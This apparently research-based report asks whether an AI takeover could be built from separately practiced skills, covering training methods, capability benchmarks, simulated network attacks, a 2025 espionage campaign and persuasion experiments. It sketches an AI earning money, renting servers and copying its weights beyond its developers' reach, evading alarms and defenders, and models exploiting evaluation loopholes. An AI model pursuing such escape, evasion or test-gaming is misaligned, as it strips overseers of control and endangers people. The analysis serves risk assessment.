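# AI takeover as a combination of separately practiced skills

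## The objection that no AI can rehearse a takeover, and the reply

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over human institutions and people cannot take it back. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the word in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* as shorthand for total human disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, instead uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This term is broader because it would also cover a system that governed nothing but had spread copies of itself across the internet, where nobody could delete them.

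A takeover does not require one machine to rule the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares humans with chimpanzees, which are out of power even though no single person or institution runs the planet.

Experts disagree sharply about whether any of this could happen. Some whom Bengio and colleagues cite find even human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Carlsmith split the worry into six claims and put the chance that all six come true by 2070 at about 5 percent, then raised it in May 2022 to more than 10 percent. The fifth claim is that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would get enough of it to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. This claim could be false even if AI systems do seek power, because they might be bad at getting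 it. One argument that they would be bad at it starts from how they learn.

### How current models learn

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the right fragments a little more likely. The model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning this way. It also takes in many descriptions of people doing things, from sales manuals to memoirs of failed coups.

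The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and makes many attempts. Each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to do what the better attempts did. This works best with a checkable reward, a score that a program can compute, for instance by running the repaired code against its tests. Developers repeat this process across many different tasks. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, sums up the result as models getting good at the things they have the chance to practice.

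A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed after training. The model can still use what it encounters during a job, such as an error message or a suspicious reply, but this information stays in its context window and does not change the underlying skill.

How much practice this takes depends on sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one player reaches club standard at chess after a thousand games and another after a million, the first is a thousand times more sample-efficient. Many researchers believe that people are far more sample-efficient than current AI systems. The comparison is difficult, though, because a person learning chess already has years of experience with seeing and planning, and a language model has already been trained on much of the written internet. Larger models tend to learn more from the same data than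 smaller ones, so the gap may shrink.

Low sample efficiency hurts an AI most against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Go programs that beat professionals have lost to strange strategies that a human player could learn. The programs needed many games against such a strategy before they could withstand it, and even then somebody could find another.

### The rehearsal objection

If AI systems need that much practice, a takeover looks like the worst possible task for them. Skeptics seldom set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

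1. An AI system becomes competent at a hard task only after a great deal of practice, either at that task or at something that serves as well.
2. No AI system can practice a takeover.
3. Nothing that AI systems do practice serves as well.
4. An AI system that attempts a takeover without being competent at it will fail, because people will notice and resist.

Together these imply that an AI system's attempt at takeover would fail.

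*AI takeover*, a web page from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, supports the second premise. It says that a takeover can happen only once and that no person has ever gained control of the whole world. Unlike the objectors, PauseAI thinks a superintelligent system would try to take over as soon as it was able, and would probably win. If the page is right about the history, pretraining offers no successful example to imitate either. The training text includes plenty of coups and conquests, all of them partial.

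*The bullseye framework*, an essay by a physicist who doubts the case for AI doom, makes an earlier form of the objection that addresses whether an AI system could practice on a small scale first. It argues that any plan for world domination would probably include steps that no amount of calculation can settle in advance. Guessing a stranger's password on the first try from a chat log is such a problem, because too much of the relevant information is missing. The AI system would have to experiment, and experiments take time, go wrong and leave traces. A failed attempt would also warn people, who would then watch more closely and spend more on safety. The second premise therefore only needs to claim that practice alerts the people the AI system is practicing against, not that practice is impossible in principle.

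The same essay also argues that developers remove the faults that damage a system's performance in the domain they care about and leave the others. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracies did not affect his chess. By the same reasoning, an AI system built for office work should be especially unreliable at conquest, because nobody has corrected its mistakes in that domain.

Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, concedes part of this objection. He writes that gaining a new capability can require trial and error, and that feedback from the real world may limit how fast that goes. People who worry about superhuman AI often point out that humanity may get only one try at controlling it. According to the objection, the AI system also gets only one try at taking over.

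Several of the premises have real weaknesses. The first fails if AI systems come to learn new tasks from a handful of examples. The fourth depends on the strength of the resistance, and Carlsmith stresses that the outcome of any bid for power depends on the opposition as well as on the system's own ability. He adds that an AI system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, selling goods and services that people want, in which case there might be little to resist until late. But the most common answer to the objection disputes the third premise.

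### The decomposition reply

According to this reply, a takeover is mostly a collection of ordinary activities with an unusual purpose. An AI system would have to break into computers, persuade people, raise money, buy equipment and services, and write software. Each of these is a subskill, an ability that a takeover would use and that AI systems also train on and use in everyday work. Companies want systems that do all five because customers pay for them. An AI system that had never attempted a takeover could therefore have enormous experience with everything a takeover involves. Someone who gives this reply can accept that AI systems need a great deal of practice and can never practice a whole takeover, but still hold that practice at other tasks can work just as well.

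The reply clearly weakens the argument from uncorrected flaws. Hacking and persuasion may once have looked like things an AI system was never meant to do. Developers now care about both, at least for security testing and sales, so they do correct faults in those skills. The Fischer argument still applies only to whatever a takeover includes beyond its parts.

The plainest published statement of the reply is in *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a page on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI progress on dangerous capabilities. The page tells one story of a takeover, says that nobody can predict how events would actually unfold, and claims that scenarios of this kind become possible once AI systems have the listed capabilities. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, by PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, the two organizations behind the site, says that some of the capabilities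 "add up to AI takeover scenarios".

The rehearsal objection is about whether a takeover attempt would work. To answer it, the capabilities have to add up to a takeover that succeeds against people who are trying to stop it. Calling a takeover "possible" is too weak an answer, because many things are possible for someone with the necessary capabilities.

Ajeya Cotra made an argument related to the decomposition reply in 2022, in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Cotra imagined a company training a model by reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks, and expected this to produce a general and creative planner that could handle new problems. This argument also denies the third premise, but it relies on a general ability that develops through varied practice and carries over to new problems, including takeover, whereas the decomposition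 reply relies on practice at the particular parts. Someone could accept either argument without the other, and the difference between them matters for what "add up" means.

### Three meanings of "add up"

In one small part of a takeover, an AI system might try to secure computing power that its developers cannot switch off. It would earn some money, set up a company, rent servers in the company's name, break into the machine that holds its weights, and copy the weights to the rented servers.

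The capabilities might add up in the sense that the system has every subskill, which this report calls possession. Such a system passes separate tests of earning money, hacking and persuading a stranger, each with a fresh start and clear instructions.

The subskills might add up in the stronger sense that the system can reliably run them in sequence. Each step then depends on the result of the one before, and any hand-off between them can fail. For example, a system might be good at both earning money and renting servers, but the server firm rejects its payment because the name on the account doesn't match the name of the company renting the servers. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents still failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. But ordinary work offers plenty of practice at hand-offs. A software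 agent makes several each time it plans a change, writes it, tests it and installs it.

In the strongest sense, the system can integrate the subskills against opponents who react. Integration means choosing which subskills to use, ordering and timing them, and changing course as other people respond, which no single subskill covers. Suppose the bank freezes the account. This may be a routine check, or somebody may have noticed something. The system could send the documents, abandon the company or go quiet for a month, and the best choice depends on what the bank's staff already suspect. Asking them would also reveal something to them. The system gets no score for its choice, and by the time it learns whether the choice was right, it may be too late to act on the answer.

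The two sides disagree mostly about integration. A skeptic can accept that AI systems have all five subskills, and even that they can carry out long sequences of steps without error, and still hold that nothing in their training resembles a contest with banks, police forces and governments that are cooperating to stop them. Showing only that AI systems have the subskills does not answer this objection.

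The defender can reply that ordinary work within a single subskill already involves opponents who react. Hackers face people who defend networks, and negotiators face people who want a better price. Carlsmith makes the related point that raw hacking skill tells us little, because what matters is how an AI system's efforts fare against the defenses of its time. Nobody has yet established whether skill at handling one opponent in one kind of contest carries over to handling many opponents in several kinds at once. It would for Cotra's general planner, but heavy practice at the separate skills might not be enough.

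Unlike human conspirators, an AI system that runs as many copies may also be able to pursue hundreds of small plans at once and drop the ones that stall, so the quality of any one plan matters less. But the more plans it pursues, the more chances people have to notice one.

*The bullseye framework* predicts that the best future AI will be a confederation of specialized systems under a manager, and suggests that the manager might not need to be especially smart. If so, combining the skills is easy, and the lack of rehearsal should matter less than the rest of the essay requires. The essay concludes that people could replace a rebellious manager with an obedient one with little loss. That may be true, but it is a point about human control and doesn't show that the rebellious manager would have been incompetent.

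### Where the list of skills comes from

The five subskills are selected from longer lists that researchers have drawn up over more than a decade. The best known is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, reproduce its six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing includes forecasting, setting priorities and planning how to reach distant goals. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes strategizing more briefly as a skill for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition, which is very nearly integration. The guide also reports Bostrom's idea that one strong skill might produce others. For example, an AI system that is good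 at AI research might build itself better social skills.

Carlsmith lists eleven mechanisms: capability enhancement, secrecy, hacking, compute, financial resources, automated infrastructure, human labor, social influence, technology development, coordination and destructive capacity. Several of these are resources rather than skills. An AI might get money, for example, through theft, investment, sales or influence over rich people.

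Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control: agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness (the AI's use of information about itself and its circumstances), oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation.

| | Bostrom (2014) | Carlsmith | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
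| Hacking | Yes | Yes | No entry |
| Persuasion | Yes, in social manipulation | Yes, in human labor and social influence | Yes |
| Fundraising | Only by implication, in economic productivity | Yes, in financial resources | No entry |
| Procurement | Only by implication, in economic productivity | Yes, in compute and human labor | No entry |
| Software engineering | In part: AI programming, in intelligence amplification | Not by name; capability enhancement comes closest | No entry |
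| Planning or strategy as a separate capability | Yes, as strategizing | No; a precondition for the whole list | No; part of agentic capabilities |

Only persuasion clearly appears in all three. Hacking has no entry in the 2026 column, but Bengio and colleagues call their table a non-exhaustive selection and discuss offensive cyber abilities in the surrounding text. The report's first edition, from January 2025, had a separate entry for them. Fundraising and procurement get the least coverage, since only Carlsmith treats money and purchases as distinct items.

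The entries also vary in how much they cover. Autonomous replication is a chain of smaller tasks, such as renting computers, passing identity checks and copying files. Bengio and colleagues show 2025 results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on such tasks. Both models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other steps were more uneven. A single "yes" in a list of capabilities can therefore cover a good deal of composition, the use of separately learned skills together in one task.

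The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to the dispute. Bostrom counts strategy as one skill among six. Carlsmith defines the systems he is worried about as ones that make plans and understand what power over people would let them do, and only then asks by what mechanisms they might gain it. Bengio and colleagues include planning in agentic capabilities, along with delegating tasks and using tools. The list of nine behind TakeOverBench, which comes from a 2023 paper called *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, includes political strategy and long-horizon planning separately. The five-skill version of the decomposition reply therefore leaves out something that all of these authors thought necessary to include. A defender can add strategy as a sixth subskill, but must then answer the skeptic's original question by explaining where AI systems practice strategy against determined opposition.

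The January 2025 edition of the safety report recorded no consensus among experts on exactly which combinations of capability levels would be sufficient to undermine human control. The 2026 edition likewise reports that experts do not agree on exactly what combination or level "would be required". However, a capability can be required without being sufficient, and the decomposition reply depends on what is sufficient. Bengio and colleagues also note, as a gap in the evidence, that capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well.

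They were firmer in judging that the AI systems of February 2026 could not yet do it, because loss of control would take several capabilities in combination, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. That judgment is recent, but they also reported that time horizons, the length of task in skilled-human working time that a model completes half the time, had been doubling about every seven months. In July 2026 an attack involving OpenAI's models struck Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the incident as an early case of significant capabilities and loss of control multiplying each other's risk.

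## Hacking and software engineering

Software engineering and hacking are the best evidence for the decomposition reply, which holds that an AI could practice the skills needed for a takeover separately. AI systems can practice these two skills more easily than the others, and researchers have measured both for years. AI systems have done well enough that a skeptic would be unwise to base the rehearsal objection on weakness in either skill. It is less clear how much the practice and the tests involve combining skills.

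### Why these skills get so much practice

Both skills suit reinforcement learning because software can check each attempt and assign a reward within seconds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes easily checked tasks as natural targets for reinforcement learning. It found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Those measures lean toward programming and mathematics, however, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

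Mistakes also have almost no consequences. A model practices on a virtual computer, and if an attempt ruins it, the developer deletes it and starts another. Thousands of these computers can run at once. If a model practiced sales on real customers, the developer could not undo the annoyance its mistakes caused.

### One training episode

In an invented example that simplifies a common training method, a model must repair a program that miscalculates delivery dates in leap years. The training system starts a container, a sealed-off computing environment that holds the program's files. The model receives a short description of the fault and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It does not see the tests that will decide its score.

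The model opens a file, runs the program with February 29 as the input, reads the error, changes a line and runs the program again. It takes each of these actions by generating text, and each result is added to its context window. After about forty steps, it outputs a message that the job is finished. The training system then runs the hidden tests and gives a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

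A single score is not very informative, so the model attempts the same task many times, say 16. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. If four of them pass, the average score is 4/16, or 0.25. The algorithm compares each attempt with this average:

A = r − r̄

Here r is the score of the attempt and r̄ is the average over all 16. A passing attempt gets A = 0.75 and a failing one gets A = −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every step of the passing attempts more likely and every step of the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to A. Useless steps in a passing attempt also become more likely, and such errors average out only over a great many attempts. The system deletes the containers and goes on to the next task.

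If all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0, every A is 0, and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can already do some of the time. Training on a complete takeover (whole practice) would have this problem even if it were safe and legal, because a system that always failed would have no successes to learn from. This gives the defender of the decomposition reply a reason to start with the parts, where some attempts succeed, but it doesn't show that the parts are enough.

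A model rewarded for passing a check learns to pass the check, which can differ from doing the job. Bengio and colleagues report that models have been exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. For instance, a model might write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

### From repairing programs to breaking into them

Much of hacking is software engineering with a different aim. A security flaw is often a programming mistake that an outsider can exploit, so a model that is good at working out why a program misbehaves already has much of what it needs to find one. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives an example. While the company was building a coding test, an agent auditing the test's material found a security vulnerability in code that an open-source project had itself adopted. Staff reviewed the finding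 and reported it to the project's maintainers.

Hacking also has checkable rewards. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organizers hide a secret string of characters on a practice computer, and any player who produces it must have broken in. A program can check the string instantly.

The best-known case of coding skill feeding hacking skill is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic stated that it had not explicitly trained the model to hack and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, practice at one thing produced skill at another, as one would expect from Cotra's argument about general ability. But coding and hacking are closely related, and learning to break programs by repairing them is a much smaller step than learning to reassure a suspicious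 banker that way.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The evidence may be clearer for exploits partly because they are easier to check. Running an exploit shows whether it works, whereas an expert can spend a day on a suspected flaw before learning that it is a false alarm.

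### How long a task can be

The most widely quoted measure of these skills is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

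p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives the horizon at 80 percent reliability, which is always shorter. If β were 1, it would be a quarter as long, so a system with a horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of just under seven.

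A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can do, based on how long the task takes people. It doesn't measure how long the system can run unattended, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where repeating an attempt helps.

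METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the longest horizons of public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In February, Bengio and colleagues had given a doubling time of seven months, at which the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year. At 3.6 months it grows tenfold. Some press accounts, including *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), described the new level as a working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

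METR needed new tasks to measure horizons this long. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in its previous suite took people eight hours or more, and METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The new suite includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human task times, including the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the trend,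 and this remains untested.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem: tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people thirty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumes, so the problem affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

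The long tasks also involve a good deal of composition. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. A system that manages this kind of debugging for the equivalent of 27 hours is making hand-offs and changing its plans as it goes, so AI systems can do more than isolated tricks. Debugging, however, does not involve an opponent who is trying to defeat the repairs.

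### Work that somebody has to accept

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear standard of success, and the people whose times set the human baseline had as little background knowledge as a new hire. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. In March 2026, METR reported that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard test of software repair, would not be merged into the project's code.

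Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models can already write correct code and that the useful question is whether a project's maintainer would accept it. Cognition built its FrontierCode tests around this question. In an earlier version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone in a container on a real problem from an open-source project. Hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria then determine the grade.

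For version 2.0, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. The instructions are deliberately incomplete. For example, a user might report a fault in one part of a program when a neighboring part has the same fault, and a thorough agent should find and fix both. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one of them scores zero. At the launch in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, compared with 54.6 percent on version 1.1. Lower-ranked models dropped more. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, fell from 47.5 to 26.3 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These percentages are weighted averages over the criteria, so they are not the share of solutions that a maintainer would accept.

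Cognition concludes that models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. All three skills would matter in a takeover, because nobody would write the AI system a specification. Companies will also pay to improve these skills, so skeptics can't count on the weakness lasting.

The Remote Labor Index is even closer to ordinary commercial work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the professional's version, and partial work gets no credit. The best agent at launch met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Common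 failures included corrupt files, missing pieces and inconsistent parts, such as a house that changed its appearance from one drawing to the next. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent.

The share of projects that AI systems finished rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Finishing a project requires many skills at once, so this is strong evidence that AI systems can combine skills. They still failed to finish 59 percent of the projects, even though the median project had taken its human professional about eleven and a half hours, well within a 27-hour time horizon measured on software. Such a horizon therefore does not carry over directly to other kinds of work.

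Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on their staff's use of AI with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. Faisal reports that, at 80 percent success, the real tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam is comparing two quite different kinds of measurement, and part of the difference may come from employees' unwritten background knowledge. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

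An AI system attempting a takeover would lack the unwritten knowledge held within the banks and agencies it dealt with, much as it lacks a new employer's. But it would have written its own plan, so it would not have to guess what a client meant.

### Complete attacks on a simulated network

Hacking tests have moved from single puzzles to whole operations. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and later steps rely on access gained in earlier ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged fewer than two steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

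Mythos Preview thus completed 69 percent of the steps but only 30 percent of the runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that comparison, averaged 16 steps, half of the total, and never completed a run. Small failure rates add up quickly over a long chain, so a model can complete most of the steps but few of the runs. An attacker whose goal lies at the end of the chain needs a complete run, although in ten attempts a single success may be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since April, so the 30 percent is better read as a sign that complete attacks have become possible than as an upper limit.

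### Who did the integrating in the 2025 espionage campaign

A real attack involves choices that the designers of a simulation make in advance, such as whom to attack and why. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organizations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and approved key steps, including the move from scouting a target to breaking in and the decision about which data to take. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six such points per campaign.

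The 80 to 90 percent estimate measures how much of the work Claude did, and a few decisions can take very little of the labor yet contain most of the strategy. Even so, Claude did a significant part of the integrating. Within each stage, it used the results of one action to choose the next and judged which of the systems it found were most valuable. The operators did the integrating between stages and decided what the campaign was for.

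It is harder to know whether the human decisions were necessary. If people approved almost everything Claude proposed, a system that approved its own proposals would have done about as well. If they often refused or redirected it, they were supplying the skill that the rehearsal objection says AI systems lack. The estimate is consistent with either case. Claude's errors give the skeptic some support, because it sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, and a person had to catch these errors before the next stage could use the findings. But these were 2025 models, and ordinary software work gives developers an incentive to make such hand-offs more reliable.

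### What the tests leave out

The institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize Mythos Preview for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. METR's tasks and FrontierCode have no opponent. The targets of the 2025 campaign and Hugging Face in July 2026 did have defenders, but there is no controlled comparison or count of attempts for real attacks.

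Developers could close some of this gap by training an attacking model against a defending model in a simulation, with the same easy resets and a checkable reward for each side. The attacker would then practice against an opponent that reacts. This would work best for software defenses. A simulated security team can cut off an account, but it is much harder to simulate an employee mentioning something strange to a colleague at lunch and the company then calling the police. Practice against an opponent may also leave weaknesses, since the Go programs that lost to strange strategies had trained by playing against themselves.

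Nearly all these tests also leave out the choice of goals, because somebody else has decided what the system should achieve and how to recognize success. METR has begun to examine tasks that leave more of this to the model. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance at designing evaluations has nonetheless improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", in METR's terms, for newer models such as Opus 5.5. There are few such tasks, and nobody can yet say how fast this ability is growing. An AI system planning a takeover would have to choose its own intermediate goals and, as with the frozen bank account, would have no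 score to guide it.

Finally, failure in these tests has no lasting consequences. In the training episode above, an attempt that tried twelve bad repairs before a good one would get the same score as one that succeeded immediately. This kind of training rewards persistence, which works well when nobody is watching and the container is deleted afterward. Against a bank or a government, the first failed attempt might start an investigation that a later success could not undo. Developers can subtract points for noisy or wasteful attempts, and companies that sell security testing have some reason to want quiet ones. But the model would then learn to avoid whatever the simulated alarm detects, and real defenders could notice other things.

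## Persuasion, fundraising and procurement

Persuasion, fundraising and procurement all depend on what other people decide. A computer can test repaired code within seconds, but it cannot immediately tell whether a donor will give again or a supplier will deliver. If AI systems need as much practice as the rehearsal objection assumes, they should be worse at these skills than at hacking. Tests of fundraising and some parts of procurement roughly fit that prediction, but tests of persuasion do not.

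### Learning without an exact check

A model learns much of what it knows about persuasion from pretraining text, which includes sales letters, campaign speeches, charity appeals, supplier contracts and forum threads in which people change each other's minds. Learning to predict this text teaches the model what a good appeal looks like, but seldom which appeals worked, because a fundraising letter rarely comes with a record of how much it raised.

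Developers then ask people to compare answers. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a score. In the standard method, the scores r₁ and r₂ of two replies have to fit the raters' choices through

P(a rater prefers reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to win, while a reply that leads by one point would win about 73 percent of the time. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the main model's attempts, much as hidden tests score a software repair. Developers also use AI models as raters, with written guidelines, because the models are faster and cheaper than people.

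These scores measure what a rater likes, and a rater may like a move that is bad for the negotiator. A shopkeeper who cheerfully agrees to a discount makes a good impression, but a rater who reads only the conversation may not notice that the shopkeeper lost money.

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models, some with extra training in persuasion, on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Developers can therefore measure how persuasive a model is, but each measurement takes several minutes of a participant's time.

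Fundraising and procurement can be scored by the bank balance, but in real life that score arrives late and depends partly on luck. A simulated business produces one faster, though it still takes a lot of computation. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. Each run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens (fragments of text) and produces a single final balance. Comparing 16 attempts, as in the earlier software example, would take roughly 1 to 1.6 billion tokens.

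Companies already use AI models in sales, customer support and purchasing, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises that model for filling out online forms and updating customer records. This use fills only part of the gap, because a deployed model's weights stay fixed and a conversation affects training only if the developer collects it and uses it for a later model. Developers can collect the ratings that users click, the conversations that users let them train on, and complaints that staff turn into new exercises. They rarely learn that a customer returned the product a month later or that a prospect never answered. The largest developers also exclude business customers' data from training by default, and that data covers much of the selling and buying.

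An AI system may therefore handle a million sales calls without learning from all of them. This makes the decomposition reply weaker for these skills, because it treats daily use as daily practice. The two are close for software, since developers can build as many practice tasks as they like, but when a skill depends on people, the system doesn't learn from most of its experience.

### A short conversation with a stranger

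AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled people in four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the researchers measured every effect against the change in that group's ratings.

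The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. They beat every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

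The human experts were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had competed for almost nine years on average, and all had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over a career. The AI models they competed against were general-purpose models with written instructions to persuade by giving information. For this skill, something other than practice at the exact task was good enough, contrary to the third premise of the rehearsal objection.

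Practice on the exact task did surprisingly little for the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward, they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI systems in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after.

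Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The most likely reason is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

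The AI systems won by typing fast, though at human speed they still matched some of the best debaters in the world. An AI system attempting a takeover could also type fast, but this advantage should help most when the other person will read long messages and doesn't already know the facts.

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, they increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

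Getting people to act may be a partly separate skill from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, and that effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behavior. Participants who learned more changed their opinions more but were not much more likely to act. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg's team therefore told the AI to describe what a donation would concretely achieve.

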